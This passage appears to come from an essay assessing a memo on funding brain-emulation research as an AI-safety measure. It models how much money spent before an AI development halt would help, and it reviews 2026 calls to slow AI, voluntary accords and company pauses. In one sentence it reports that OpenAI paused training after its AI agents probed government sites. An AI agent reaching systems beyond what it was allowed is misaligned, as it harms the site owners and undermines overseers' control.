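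Neurons take one to three months to mature before researchers can experiment on them, and researchers would want at least one batch to derive the rules and another to check them. They would also have to finish most of each step before starting the next, since a mistake in the human scan would destroy the brain without producing an emulation. The author considers six months possible if everything works the first time, but thinks more than a year is more realistic.

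A superintelligence might find a faster way to emulate brains. One reason to doubt this is that a scanner would have to extract petabytes of information from a living brain, and no known method comes close to doing so without damaging it. This is a reasonable argument about known methods, but it doesn't justify much confidence about what a superintelligence could never invent.

On the other hand, a year could easily be too short. Scanning a brain in three months would take about 64,000 of the improved microscopes, and manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. The author assumes that factories could build the improved microscopes while biologists worked on the update rules.

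If companies kept improving AI during that year, then by the time the first emulation started work, AI systems would be far more capable than the ones that had helped build it, and the emulation could do little to make them safe. Emulations would therefore matter to the transition mainly if the world halted AI development and maintained the halt.

The halt would also have to start at the right time. The one-year estimate assumes that AGI does much of the research, so people would have to trust it to run the laboratories while forbidding anyone to make it more capable. Salamon's suggestion of using a partly controlled AGI to develop emulations requires the same. If the halt began before AGI, researchers would have to work with weaker tools, and the halt might have to last for decades.

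### How much an earlier start would help

Suppose that research funded before a halt begins would make emulations ready T months into the halt, and that without it they would take Δ months longer. The funding makes a difference only if the halt lasts at least T months but collapses before T + Δ months.

Let h be the chance per month that the halt collapses, and assume that it stays constant. The halt lasts for T months with probability e⁻ʰᵀ. Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not the risk from emulations that it stood for in the previous section. The chance of a collapse in the following Δ months is about hΔ if Δ is small. The chance that the money makes a difference is therefore

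P ≈ hΔ × e⁻ʰᵀ

A fragile halt would collapse before emulations were ready with or without the money, and a solid one would last long enough in both cases. To find the worst instability for which money helps most, take the derivative with respect to h, which is Δe⁻ʰᵀ(1 − hT). It is zero when h = 1/T, so that the halt lasts T months on average. Putting this value back into the formula gives the maximum:

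P = Δ/(eT)

The memo's author estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save about 0.3 months out of 12. On that estimate, the spending has at most about a 0.9 per cent chance of making a difference (0.3/(2.718 × 12)).

| Average length of the halt | Chance that the money makes a difference |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 0.4% |

The time saved is small because AGI could quickly redo most of the work people did before it. A mouse connectome, for example, would help only if its makers had recorded the right molecules, and nobody can check that until the update rules are known. The author guesses that if AGI is ten years away, everything the field does before then will save two months, and $100 million will be about 15 per cent of the field's spending.

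The author gives a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful in principle and a 10 per cent chance that a halt is politically possible, and assumes that having emulations before the halt collapsed would cut existential risk by 10 percentage points. The author also lowers the 0.9 per cent to 0.3 per cent, since the halt is unlikely to have exactly the most favourable length. Multiplying these four figures gives an overall reduction in risk of three in a million.

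If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, reducing its probability by three in a million is equivalent to saving 24,000 lives for about $4,000 each. Whether that is a good use of $100 million depends on what else the money could do for safety, and the author suspects that other projects would do more.

The calculation also leaves out any harm from the research. If the research brought AGI forward by 0.8 days, the memo's estimate, and each year of preparation for AGI reduced the risk by one percentage point, the lost time would add about 22 in a million to the risk, seven times the benefit. But raising both of the 10 per cent guesses to 50 per cent would make the benefit 25 times larger, enough to outweigh the harm. The case for funding emulation as a safety measure therefore depends on political guesses at least as much as on neuroscience.

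### What the calls to slow AI have led to

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. ANI's news article *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to having the evaluators and that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same.

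OpenAI has also paused some of its own work. In August it announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training of its latest models after further incidents with its AI agents, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. These pauses show that a company will sometimes stop after incidents with its own systems, but they did not bind anyone else.

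Governments have gone less far. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, described in the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The talks might eventually lead to limits that both countries could enforce.

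By early October, the calls had produced promises, inspections and pauses by individual companies, but no general halt. A halt long enough for emulations would have to bind every leading developer for at least a year, just when AGI had become available and was presumably worth a great deal of money. Given the events of 2026, the author's 10 per cent looks neither absurdly low nor obviously too high, since a worse accident could change politics quickly.

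### When emulations could matter more

The memo puts spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Its author accepts that spending on the scale of AI investment could bring emulations much closer, but doubts that anyone will provide it before AGI. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to invest more than seven times Schons's $100 billion in that year alone.

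A sudden billion dollars would also be hard to spend well. If the field began with 500 people and doubled every two years, it would take six years to reach 4,000, the author's upper estimate of the number needed to scan a human brain in one year. The author expects almost no benefit if AGI is less than five years away.

Work on the update rules would be the most useful early project, because they would take up most of the time after AGI. If the halt had a 50 per cent chance of lasting six months and a 25 per cent chance of lasting twelve, a project that cut the wait for emulations from twelve months to six could have up to a 25 per cent chance of making a difference. The author considers this project the least likely to succeed without AGI's help, and it is also the research AI developers would most like to use.

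A halt that began before AGI would make conventional brain research more valuable. Suppose emulations would take 25 years with extra funding and 27 without it. By the same formula, the chance that the funding would make a difference is at most 2/(2.718 × 25), or about 3 per cent. If the halt was secure enough to last much longer, emulations could still be very important, but a two-year delay would matter little.

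Slow progress in AI would give emulations more time to arrive, even without a halt in AI development. If AGI had still not been built by 2048 and Schons's optimistic date proved right, emulations might be cheap, numerous and ahead of rival AI systems. The arguments about wages, superorganisms and stolen copies would then matter as much as the hope that emulations could help with alignment.

Emulations could also matter after a successful transition to AGI. The memo excludes this from its scope, but mentions that emulations might take part in a long period of reflection about what humanity should do next. People might also want to upload to live longer. By then, AGI could help them determine how faithful a copy was before anyone relied on it, and there would be no race to finish. If uploading were delayed by a few years, some people who had hoped to upload would die first, but the existential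 risk would hardly change, so these later uses are a weak reason to speed up the research now.
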